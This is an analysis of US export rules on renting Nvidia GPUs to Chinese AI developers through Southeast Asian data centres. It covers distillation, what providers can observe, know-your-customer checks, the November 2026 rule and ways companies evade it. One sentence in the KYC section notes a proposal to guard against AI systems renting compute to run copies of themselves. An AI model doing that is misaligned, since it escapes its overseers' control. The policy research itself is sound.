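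These methods saved a lot of money. Hugging Face puts the cost of turning DeepSeek's V3 into its reasoning model R1 at under $300,000. At the October 2026 price, $300,000 would rent the 757 H100s allowed under the US threshold for about six days. Later models have probably used much more reinforcement learning, but R1 shows that a small cluster can do a lot when the base model already exists.

Efficiency explains why Chinese models need less compute than outsiders expected. It explains less well why they are close to American models in capability, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies use them too. An OpenAI research lead credited DeepSeek's GRPO with accelerating work at most American laboratories, and Anthropic thinks it is more efficient than its rivals. Efficiency cannot make up for having fewer chips unless Chinese developers are more efficient than American ones.

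**Training on other models' outputs**, called distillation, could narrow the gap directly. A developer sends a leading model many thousands of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The expensive work of discovering good answers has already been done in someone else's data centre. US officials have accused Chinese laboratories of distillation and warn that some forms may violate intellectual property rights, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026).

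Distillation is consistent with the pattern of Chinese models following close behind the leading American ones without clearly passing them. It reduces the need for compute without removing it, because the developer still has to train a good base model first and then needs GPUs to serve the finished model. Distillation also resembles renting, because the developer pays by the token for output generated on American chips.

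The best evidence for the importance of rented compute is what developers say about losing it. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to overseas compute, according to 정. If its progress is roughly proportional to its compute, overseas chips would supply about half of its development compute, twice IFP's average for Chinese companies. Reuters also found that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, was having difficulty with GLM-5.5, a model it had planned to release in November.

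The Z.ai example is weaker evidence than it looks, because data centres that already served Chinese customers had until February to get a licence, so the rule itself should not have cut Z.ai off within days. Its providers may have acted early, Nvidia's quota may have had an effect, or the model may have had ordinary technical problems. Moonshot's forecast is more useful, though it may be a worst case.

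Overseas rental probably explains much of the speed at which Chinese companies have released models and much of their ability to serve users abroad. No one has proven that any particular model, including Kimi K3, was trained this way. A single training run is small compared with the rented, smuggled and domestic supplies, so national totals cannot show which chips a developer used, though the developer's or data centre's records could.

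### Have neoclouds widened access?

The argument that neoclouds have widened access to compute is strongest for companies just below the frontier. INF Tech could use chips in Jakarta that it could not have imported. India's programme could offer GPUs without first building a supercomputer. An engineer with a credit card can rent a chip that costs as much as a car for just a few hours. None of this requires an account with a hyperscaler, and competition from neoclouds has probably kept prices lower than they would otherwise be.

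Renting has also let more companies develop frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. If every developer had needed to own its data centres, Google, Meta and xAI might have had few rivals. This is mostly due to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, which rented far more compute to OpenAI and Anthropic than the neoclouds did.

At the scale of a leading training run, neoclouds have mainly added capacity for companies that already had the most compute. Microsoft accounted for about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. It rented out some of the capacity to smaller companies through its own cloud, but it decided who got access and at what price.

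This is hard to change because lenders want a long contract with a customer who is certain to pay, and a start-up with 18 months of cash cannot offer that. New capacity does not solve the problem either. The amount added each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, but the largest developers reserve much of it before it is built, and leading training runs may also grow.

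Smaller customers would gain most from a fall in demand. If large customers had reserved more than they needed, they would try to sublet the excess for short periods, and neoclouds with empty data halls would have to accept shorter contracts. Some AI start-ups were already trying to sublet servers in early December 2026.

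## What can a provider know about its customers and their work?

A company that rents out GPUs knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer rents and for how long. It usually cannot see the customer's data, code or model, and it may not know who is behind the company that signed the contract. US rules on renting depend mostly on who that is, which is also the easiest of these facts for a customer to hide.

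### What the operator can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined cloud companies' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to find out what they record. Records of the hardware used and the hours of use are the most reliable, because the provider controls the machines and customers can hardly falsify the data. Names, billing addresses and IP addresses are much easier to fake. The form of rental determines what else a provider can see.

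| Form of rental | What the operator can see besides identity and billing | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Bare servers | Power draw, volume of network traffic, hardware faults | Software, data and models |
| Managed cluster | The same, plus the size and timing of each job and how busy each GPU is | Data and models, and usually the code |
| Virtual machine | Power, traffic and the load on the physical server | What is inside the virtual machine |
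| Model access priced per token | Prompts, answers and which model is running | Who is using the customer's app |

A colocation landlord sees even less. It can measure the power going to a neocloud's servers, but it has no dealings with the neocloud's customers.

Customers usually encrypt their data in storage and in transit. A GPU normally has to process data unencrypted, so someone who controls the physical server might be able to copy it, but providers design their systems and contracts to prevent this. Some newer chips keep data hidden even from the operator by encrypting it in memory, a technique called confidential computing. Heim and colleagues hope that customers could eventually use the same technique to prove facts about a training run without revealing anything else, though this needs more development.

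SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, told BIS that export controls would not work if they relied on cloud companies knowing what models their customers were developing. This objection is fair for rules about a model's contents, but providers need much less information to comply with rules about the amount of compute.

A provider can use an invoice to rule out some training runs. Even if they ran perfectly for 90 days, INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta could perform at most 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits, or 9 × 10²⁵ at 8 bits. Indosat could therefore be sure, without looking at INF Tech's files, that the cluster had not completed a 16-bit or 8-bit training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time, though it could not rule out that INF Tech had another cluster elsewhere.

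### Can training be told from inference?

An operator can often recognise a large training run from the outside. Thousands of GPUs work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. When a cluster serves a model to the public, the load rises and falls with users' requests, and the servers exchange much less data with one another. The providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed often already collected this kind of information to improve their services.

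Researchers have tested automated versions of this idea. A team at MIT released measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, and programs trained on those measurements could distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Other researchers got similar results for scientific computing, in some cases from power use alone.

Heim and colleagues doubt that these results would hold in a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, whereas real customers' software varies much more. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

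Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are large training runs, and its program misclassifies 5 per cent of the large training runs and 5 per cent of the other jobs. It will correctly flag nine or ten of the training runs and wrongly flag about 500 other jobs, so only 2 per cent of its alarms will be right. The provider can avoid most of these false alarms by first excluding every customer without enough chips for a large run. If that leaves 30 customers, the program might wrongly flag one or two, and staff can ask them what they are doing.

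In rough outline, Heim and colleagues propose that a provider list which of its clusters are big enough to train a leading model, verify the identity of anyone who wants one, and have the customer declare what it will be used for. Software would then compare the declaration with the cluster's behaviour, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases.

A customer that wants to mislead the provider can change how its software behaves, though this probably makes the work slower. It can also split its work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. Reinforcement learning has made it harder to tell what a customer is doing, because servers generating practice answers look a lot like servers answering the public.

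The distinction between training and running models hardly matters for the November 2026 rule, however, because the threshold covers compute used for either. The operator instead has to tell language models from commercial recommender systems, since only the recommenders are exempt. The MIT results suggest that different types of model leave different traces, but an operator would need a test that reliably distinguishes these two.

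### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to verify their clients' identities, and for riskier clients they also look for the beneficial owner, whoever ultimately owns or controls the account holder. These are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks. For a large compute customer, a provider needs to know who owns the company, who will use the chips and whether a reseller is involved.

The case of the developer whose engineers flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives shows why checking the contract alone is not enough. A provider could have traced the developer's Singaporean subsidiary to China through company records. A Malaysian company later replaced the subsidiary, and a search for the new company's owners might have found no link to China. But the data centre knew who the real user was, because it had suggested the change.

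Banks have a similar conflict of interest, since they earn money from the clients they are supposed to investigate. Governments deal with it by inspecting and fining banks, and a KYC scheme for compute would probably need the same.

Stricter checks are practical for at least the largest customers, because there are few of them. Heim and colleagues note that banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on high-risk clients, and they suggest that compute providers may have to do the same when a rich customer is trying to hide its identity.

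### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) made the main early proposal to change this. The government would set a threshold in total operations, which providers could calculate from the chip-hours they already bill for. Above that threshold, providers would verify customers, keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. The government could also require providers to refuse companies on the Entity List. Egan and Heim also considered AI systems that might try to rent compute for copies of themselves, and wanted providers to check that every customer was a genuine legal entity.

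One argument against a complete ban on Chinese access is that a provider can see how much compute a tenant uses and cut it off at any time. A ban would give up that advantage and push Chinese companies towards other suppliers. The argument works only if the provider knows who the tenant is and is willing to act.

Heim and colleagues expanded the idea in 2024, proposing that providers protect their customers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers told regulators and cut off customers that broke the rules. Most of the detailed information would stay with the provider unless a regulator had a reason to ask for it.

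In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained powerful models. The law firm Benesch explains that BIS proposed rules on 29 January 2024 to carry out that order and a 2021 order on verifying foreign customers. The rules would have required each US provider to have a written Customer Identification Program, and comments were due by 29 April, according to *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024).

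The proposal had two weaknesses as a control on neoclouds abroad. According to Rapa and Evans in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, it applied to US providers and their foreign resellers, so an Indonesian phone company renting out its own servers would have been outside it. It also defined a large AI model partly by whether the model could help with cyberattacks, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. A provider that cannot see a model has little chance of judging whether it meets that definition, although BIS planned to publish more technical guidance.

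President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting training runs, and BIS does not seem to have finalized the 2024 proposal. Its main ideas returned in 2026 as conditions on access to American chips. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes the arrangement as access to controlled technology in exchange for due diligence. These conditions also cover foreign operators that the 2024 proposal would have missed, as long as they want American chips.

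### What the 2026 rules ask providers to check

The January 2026 rule, which made it easier to sell H200s to China, has the more detailed requirements. The exporter must send BIS a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and physical security. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that no military user or blacklisted company will get remote access to the chips or to any algorithm trained on them.

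The buyer and its cloud customers also may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. An operator would struggle to enforce this, because downloading weights looks like downloading any other large encrypted file. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to use. On a literal reading, they would need BIS's permission before releasing a model trained on these H200s.

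The November rule applies to far more data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from China and the other D:5 countries. But the licence requirement still depends on where a company is headquartered, so INF Tech counts as Chinese even though its founder is an American citizen.

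In the examples below, each customer wants more compute than the threshold allows.

| Who signs the contract | What the operator finds | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A Singaporean company | A Shenzhen company owns all of it | Yes, because the ultimate parent is in China |
| A Malaysian company with local owners | It will pass the whole cluster on to a Shenzhen company | Yes, because the rule covers indirect access |
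| A Singaporean company | A Chinese group owns a third of it | Unclear, and the operator needs to find out who controls it |
| A Malaysian company | It refuses to name its owners | Unclear, and going ahead would be risky |

The rule applies to a supplier that has "knowledge" of how the chips will be used. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it when a company ignores what it knows or deliberately avoids finding out. An operator that never asks who owns its largest customer therefore cannot count on ignorance as a defence, though one that makes a serious effort to find out and is deceived has a much better case.

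Morrison Foerster notes that a supplier's liability also depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction. A server maker that sells to a Malaysian neocloud in good faith should not become liable if the neocloud finds a Chinese tenant two years later. The neocloud would then need the licence, and it is better placed to know about the tenant.

### Checking where a chip is

Some checks concern the chip instead of the customer. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware, so that another machine cannot answer for it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which sets a limit on the distance:

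greatest possible distance = time for the round trip × signal speed ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows at most 100 kilometres of fibre between the two machines. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 kilometres, which fits a data centre in Johor. A reply from a chip in Inner Mongolia, about 4,400 kilometres away, would take at least 44 milliseconds.

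A slow reply proves much less, because cables take detours and busy networks add delays. A chip that takes 50 milliseconds to reply may be in Inner Mongolia or in Johor with a bad connection. Measuring from several places helps, and a rough location is enough to tell Malaysia from northern China. The method also works only if the secret key stays secret and the chip is connected, though a chip that stops replying is itself a reason to investigate.

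Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built similar software, which customers could choose to install. The location tracking Nvidia announced in late November 2026, after the Megaspeed allegations, will be compulsory for overseas buyers. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips sold abroad. Nvidia's sales terms will partly achieve this, but a company can change its terms more easily than Congress can change a law.

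Location checks are useful against smuggling, but they cannot identify a remote user. Identifying one requires examining the operator's contracts and customer records.

### Privacy, cost and lost business

SIIA warns that customers regard even the volume of their training data and their training methods as trade secrets. KYC checks do not require customers to disclose either, and providers already keep billing records. Closer monitoring is harder to defend. Heim and colleagues concede that some detailed server measurements could reveal something about a customer's data, and they suggest occasional checks for less risky customers. Foreign customers may also object to a US agency receiving information about them, and local privacy law may support their objection.

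The cost of investigating a customer's owners looks modest for large contracts. If it is $100,000, that is 0.7 per cent of the roughly $14 million a year that a customer just under the threshold pays to rent 222 B300s. For a customer renting 2,304 GPUs at the same hourly price, as many as INF Tech rented, it would be about 0.07 per cent. A small neocloud may find it harder to hire people who can do this work, and it has to keep checking because customers can change owners. BIS estimates that an export licence application takes about half an hour to submit, which almost certainly excludes the time needed to investigate a buyer's remote users.

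Providers also fear losing customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. This was a serious problem for the 2024 proposal, since customers could avoid it by leaving American cloud companies, and Heim and colleagues thought their own scheme needed other countries to join. The 2026 rules reduce the problem by applying to the chips wherever they are, so a customer in Jakarta or Oslo faces the same questions if it wants Nvidia's best GPUs.

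A buyer can still choose Chinese chips, and location tracking could make them more tempting, because China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. A location check does not by itself let anyone read a customer's data or switch off its chips, but buyers have to trust Nvidia's software to do only what the company promises.

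## What has the November 2026 rule changed, and can it work?

The rule disrupted the rental business in Southeast Asia within two weeks, almost three months before existing data centres need a licence. Banks held back loans, Nvidia reportedly stopped shipments, and operators looked for customers to replace Chinese ones. The rule will probably stop large Chinese companies from openly renting big new clusters. Small customers can rent much as before, and companies willing to rent under someone else's name now have more reason to do so.

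### What happened in November?

Much of the story comes from people who would not give their names.

| Reported on | Event | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November | Nvidia tells partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies | Five unnamed people |
| 12 November | Chinese companies try to reserve GPUs abroad | Three unnamed people |
| 18 November | Malaysia says its data centres should comply with the US rule | Johari Abdul Ghani, trade minister |
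| 25 November | Asian operators look for American and European customers | Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute |
| 26 November | Nvidia stops server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia | Three unnamed people |

The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* relied on two unnamed sources, and the rule did later appear.

According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia's sales staff passed on the 51 per cent quota by word of mouth, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. The US rule is far stricter. At a site with 5,000 B300s, it allows an operator to rent about 222 to Chinese companies without a licence, whereas the quota would allow 2,450.

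Before the rule, Chinese companies feared that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed would push Washington to act, according to The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). One big Chinese cloud provider discussed reserving capacity abroad, and other companies contacted data centres. Any reservations may not have helped much. The 90-day grace period is for data centres that were already supplying Chinese customers, so a large cluster that a customer had reserved but not started using by 12 November apparently needs a licence from the first day.

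Malaysia responded quickly. Johari said the government would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it knew the requirements, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A week later, the Financial Times reported that the government had told them to comply. Malaysia has no obvious law of its own for punishing an operator that ignores the US rule, but an operator that wants more American chips has a strong reason to comply.

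The reported halt in Nvidia's shipments may matter less than it seems. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not let them ship their orders, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). But since 19 November they have needed a licence to send advanced chips to most buyers there. The halt goes further than the law only if it also covers American-owned data centres, which are exempt from the licence requirement, and the reports don't make clear whether it does. An industry insider told Yicai Global that the suspension was temporary, while the Financial Times' sources left this unclear.

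Banks may have had the largest effect so far. They halted about $500 million in loans to Aolani Cloud, the company that planned to install 36,000 B200s for ByteDance, according to a summary of Financial Times reporting in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). That is about a fifth of the $2.5 billion the hardware might cost. If the loans were for this project, it is in serious trouble. Another company, which has a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients, asked to extend its loans, and its lenders delayed. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital had not fled but had "become more selective". The risk that BIS will refuse a licence can be enough to make a bank hold back.

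### Are there too many GPUs or too few?

According to Stan, Jain says neoclouds across Asia that sell to Tencent and other Chinese companies have excess capacity and are "trying to broker it into the US". Jain's company brokers such deals, and he would not name any buyers or sellers. CNBC reports that more people have been listing Nvidia GPUs for resale since the rule came out.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If these were three- to five-year contracts at $4.00 to $4.60 per GPU-hour, they would cover between 70,000 and 105,000 GPUs. At about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, that is 180,000 to 260,000 H100e, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the compute that the Institute for Progress estimates Chinese companies rent abroad. Some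 of this business may only be delayed, so the permanent loss could be much smaller.

Other figures point to a shortage. Unnamed supply-chain sources in a Taiwanese newspaper put the wait at 26 to 40 weeks for new B300s and 14 to 26 weeks for GB300s.

Long waits and spare capacity can exist at the same time because the waits apply to new servers, while the spare capacity is in servers that are already running or about to be delivered. A customer in California might also prefer to wait for a cluster in Texas rather than take one in Johor from a company that has just lost its main client. Contracts, security checks and doubts about the operator's finances matter much more than distance, which makes little difference for training.

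The surplus also looks small compared with the world market. Chinese companies rent about a million H100e abroad, while the world had about 20 million at the end of 2025 and has more now. Even if all that rented capacity lost its tenants, the supply available to everyone else would grow by less than 5 per cent. The B300's rental price fell 7 per cent in November after a long rise, which is consistent with a modest surplus. Some of that fall may have come before the rule, since the index compares the end of October with 24 November.

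Inside China, by contrast, the price is rising. A smuggled B300 machine cost $2.8 million in early November, according to Downing, and up to $3.4 million in Shenzhen by 25 November, according to Stan. Downing calls the machine a rack and Stan calls it a server, so it is unclear how many GPUs the price covers. At $3.4 million, each GPU would cost $47,000 if the machine has 72, hardly more than Indosat paid for GB200s in an ordinary sale, or $425,000 if it has eight. Eight is more likely, because B300s usually come in eight-GPU servers and smugglers charge for their risk. In that case, one smuggled GPU costs as much as renting the same chip abroad for nearly seven years.

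GPUs are cheaper outside China than inside, as one would expect if the barrier between the two markets were working. But the price of smuggled GPUs was already high before the rule took effect, so the rule can explain only the latest part of the gap.

### Licences and official replies

No company seems to have said publicly that it has applied for a licence under the rule. Some may have applied without announcing it, since US law keeps the contents of licence applications confidential. One executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply.

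US agencies normally have up to 90 days to settle an export licence application, so an operator that applies in December could still be waiting on 17 February, the deadline for having a licence. It would then have to cut off its Chinese customers or risk losing access to new chips. BIS could avoid this by deciding quickly or extending the deadline.

Malaysia's official response has been cooperative, with some reservations. Johari told Reuters that the rule would give investors "clear direction", but he also asked Washington to clarify how licensing works and what data centres may provide to third parties. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips, adding, "We cannot simply accuse." Singapore and the United States are both investigating Megaspeed.

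China responded more angrily. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry said what it would do.

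The threat came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both ministries also said the rule went against understandings between the two sides, which suggests Beijing wants to negotiate over it. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, the United States suspended for a year a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, so operators and banks have to consider that Washington might trade this rule away too.

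### The case for the rule

The best argument for the rule is that the old position made no sense. The United States stopped ByteDance from buying B300s for its own data centre in Malaysia but let it rent the same chips from another company there. BIS makes this argument when it says the rule brings protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments. In a passage that Johnson quotes, the rule gives its aim as undermining Chinese companies' ability to train advanced AI models on American chips.

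The idea also has support in both parties, as the House vote on the Remote Access Security Act showed.

A control on chip exports cannot do what its designers intended if it does not cover perhaps a quarter of China's AI compute and an even larger share of its growth.

The rule only narrows the gap between renting and buying, though, because BIS's licensing policy is still more lenient on renting. If BIS approves many rental applications, renting will remain the easier route.

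### Would it be better to keep renting to China?

Critics argue that the United States should prefer renting chips to selling them, because an operator can cut off a tenant but not a buyer. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that controlling digital access is also more precise than restricting chip sales. American policy looks odd on this view, because BIS relaxed its terms for selling H200s to China in January 2026 and then restricted rentals in November.

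The reply is that the power to cut off a customer does little if operators don't use it, and before November they had strong commercial reasons not to.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because the rule requires a licence for rental rather than banning it. BIS could license a cluster that serves Chinese shopping apps, demand regular reports on its use, and refuse to license one for Moonshot's next model. That would be roughly the selective control Egan and Heim had in mind. BIS would need clear criteria and people to apply them, and it has not yet shown that it has either.

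### Chinese chips, resentful hosts and few inspectors

Nvidia argues that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide". If customers cannot rent Nvidia chips, they may buy Huawei's, and the money will help Huawei improve. Some evidence supports this. A senior industry insider told Yicai Global that China's internet companies will keep building with domestic servers in 2027, even if they progress more slowly and earn less, because none of them dares to fall behind. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre expert, expects some Southeast Asian operators to also consider Chinese chips, though he says the chips still need time to mature.

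But Beijing was promoting domestic chips long before the rule. In late 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Chinese companies that rented Nvidia chips abroad were also buying whatever domestic chips they could get, so the rule adds to demand that Huawei was already struggling to meet. Over a year or two, losing Nvidia chips should hurt Chinese developers more than the extra sales help Huawei. That could easily reverse over ten years, but nobody can tell yet whether it will.

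The host countries have good reason to complain. The five-country control applies even to an Indonesian hospital, and its exemption favours American companies over local ones that want to own GPUs. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that operators have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one unnamed person's guess, but he explained that operators had reserved about half of some large electricity deals for Chinese clients. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also identifies projects that depend on Chinese demand as the vulnerable ones. Data centres that mainly run social media and online shops are safer.

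So far Malaysia's government has shown little open resentment. But it has a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington, so its politeness may be weak evidence of its views.

Of the objections to the rule, enforcement could matter most in practice. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists enforcement capacity and compliance costs among the open questions. In 2025 BIS reportedly had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, though it may have added others since. At one site a week, one officer would need more than a year and a half to visit the 85 large data centres that the New York Times counted in four of the countries. On a visit, the officer can confirm that the GPUs are there but not who is using them.

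There are also small signs of haste. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS staff therefore have to interpret a rule they did not mainly write, which may help explain the lack of guidance. When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed's related companies a few days later, it listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia. Malaysia's investment agency had no record of the company there, and Tan identifies it as an Indonesian subsidiary.

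BIS does have help, because a few companies can block most big projects by refusing to take part. Nvidia sells through a small number of server makers, and large clusters need bank loans. The events of November suggest that these companies will refuse. This makes the rule strong against a deal like Aolani's, where everyone knows the customer is ByteDance, but much weaker when a Malaysian company with local owners signs the contract and the bank does not know that the engineers are in Beijing.

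### Where could Chinese demand go?

The customer-based control applies in Norway and Japan as much as in Malaysia, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by moving to another country. However, most buyers in Japan or Norway need no licence to import the chips, so BIS has one fewer chance to ask about the final user. This gives a company that intends to lie about its ownership a reason to choose a country outside the five listed countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, but would have to notice the problem first.

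A more obvious way to avoid the control is to rent small clusters from many unconnected operators and keep each one under the threshold. This works for some companies and not for others. At up to 300 GB200-type GPUs per operator:

| What the company wants to replace | GPUs | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster just under the threshold | 300 | 1 |
| INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta | 2,304 | 8 |
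| ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia | 36,000 | 120 |

SemiAnalysis lists 323 GPU providers worldwide, many of them tiny, so ByteDance could not realistically find 120 with the right chips and no links to one another. INF Tech could probably find eight. Eight separate clusters could serve users or generate practice answers for reinforcement learning, but they could not easily train one large model. If the customer balanced one workload across all eight, BIS might treat them as linked data centres and add up their computing power.

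SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models in China and run them abroad. This makes sense for developers that publish their weights. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud downloads Moonshot's latest open-weight model and sells access to Indonesian companies. The neocloud is supplying compute to its own customers, not to Moonshot, so it probably needs no licence under the customer-based control. Moonshot's model could spread through Southeast Asia on Nvidia chips that Moonshot is not allowed to rent in bulk. The neocloud's position would be less clear if Moonshot took a share of the revenue, because the rule also covers compute provided "for" a Chinese company.

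Developers training models in China could use Huawei's chips, apply to import H200s, or buy from smugglers. According to SemiAnalysis's data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China. Based on Epoch AI's figure for the H100's IT power, 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million H100s, which is close to the Institute for Progress's smuggling estimate. The total computing power would be higher if many of the chips were Blackwells.

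More smuggling would be the worst result for the United States, because it would lose even the chance to cut off access. At grey-market prices, smuggled chips are probably too expensive to replace most rentals, but those prices also give smugglers a very large profit on each server they get through.

Chinese companies could also rent GPUs inside the United States, because the customer-based control does not seem to cover such rentals. This looks like a drafting gap. Large American cloud companies would probably hesitate to exploit it for a politically awkward customer, but a small neocloud with idle servers might be tempted.

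### What would show by mid-2027 whether the rule is working?

By July 2027 the February deadline will be several months old, and some of these signs should be visible.

| What to look at | If the rule is working | If it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad | About 1 million H100e or less | Near 1.9 million H100e |
| Licences for Chinese tenants | Few, mostly for services and not for training | Many, including for large training clusters |
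| Smuggling | Prices stay high and seizures do not reveal much larger flows | Prices fall while more servers turn up in China |
| Moonshot's major models | At most one after Kimi K3 | Two after Kimi K3, about six months apart |
| Local buyers in the five countries | Hospitals and start-ups get licences within weeks | They wait for months or buy Chinese chips |

The first row is the most direct test. The Institute for Progress forecast that, with steady growth, the total would have reached about 1.9 million H100e by the middle of 2027. The total will be harder to estimate than before because companies that now hide their rentals will drop out of the public record. It would be a bad sign if known Chinese rentals fell but the number of empty data centres did not rise, since this would suggest that the same customers were still there under other names.

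Moonshot's releases are a weaker test, although the company has forecast a slowdown if it loses overseas compute. A new model in January would be little evidence either way, because Moonshot would have trained most of it before the deadline. A second one by July would suggest that the forecast was too pessimistic or that Moonshot had found compute elsewhere. A long gap between releases could equally come from ordinary technical problems, so it would be stronger evidence that the rule was responsible if Z.ai and Alibaba slowed down too.

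The last row covers the rule's downside. If BIS is still taking months to approve a hundred GPUs for an Indonesian hospital in July 2027, the five-country control will have made Huawei more attractive to buyers, regardless of how it has affected ByteDance.
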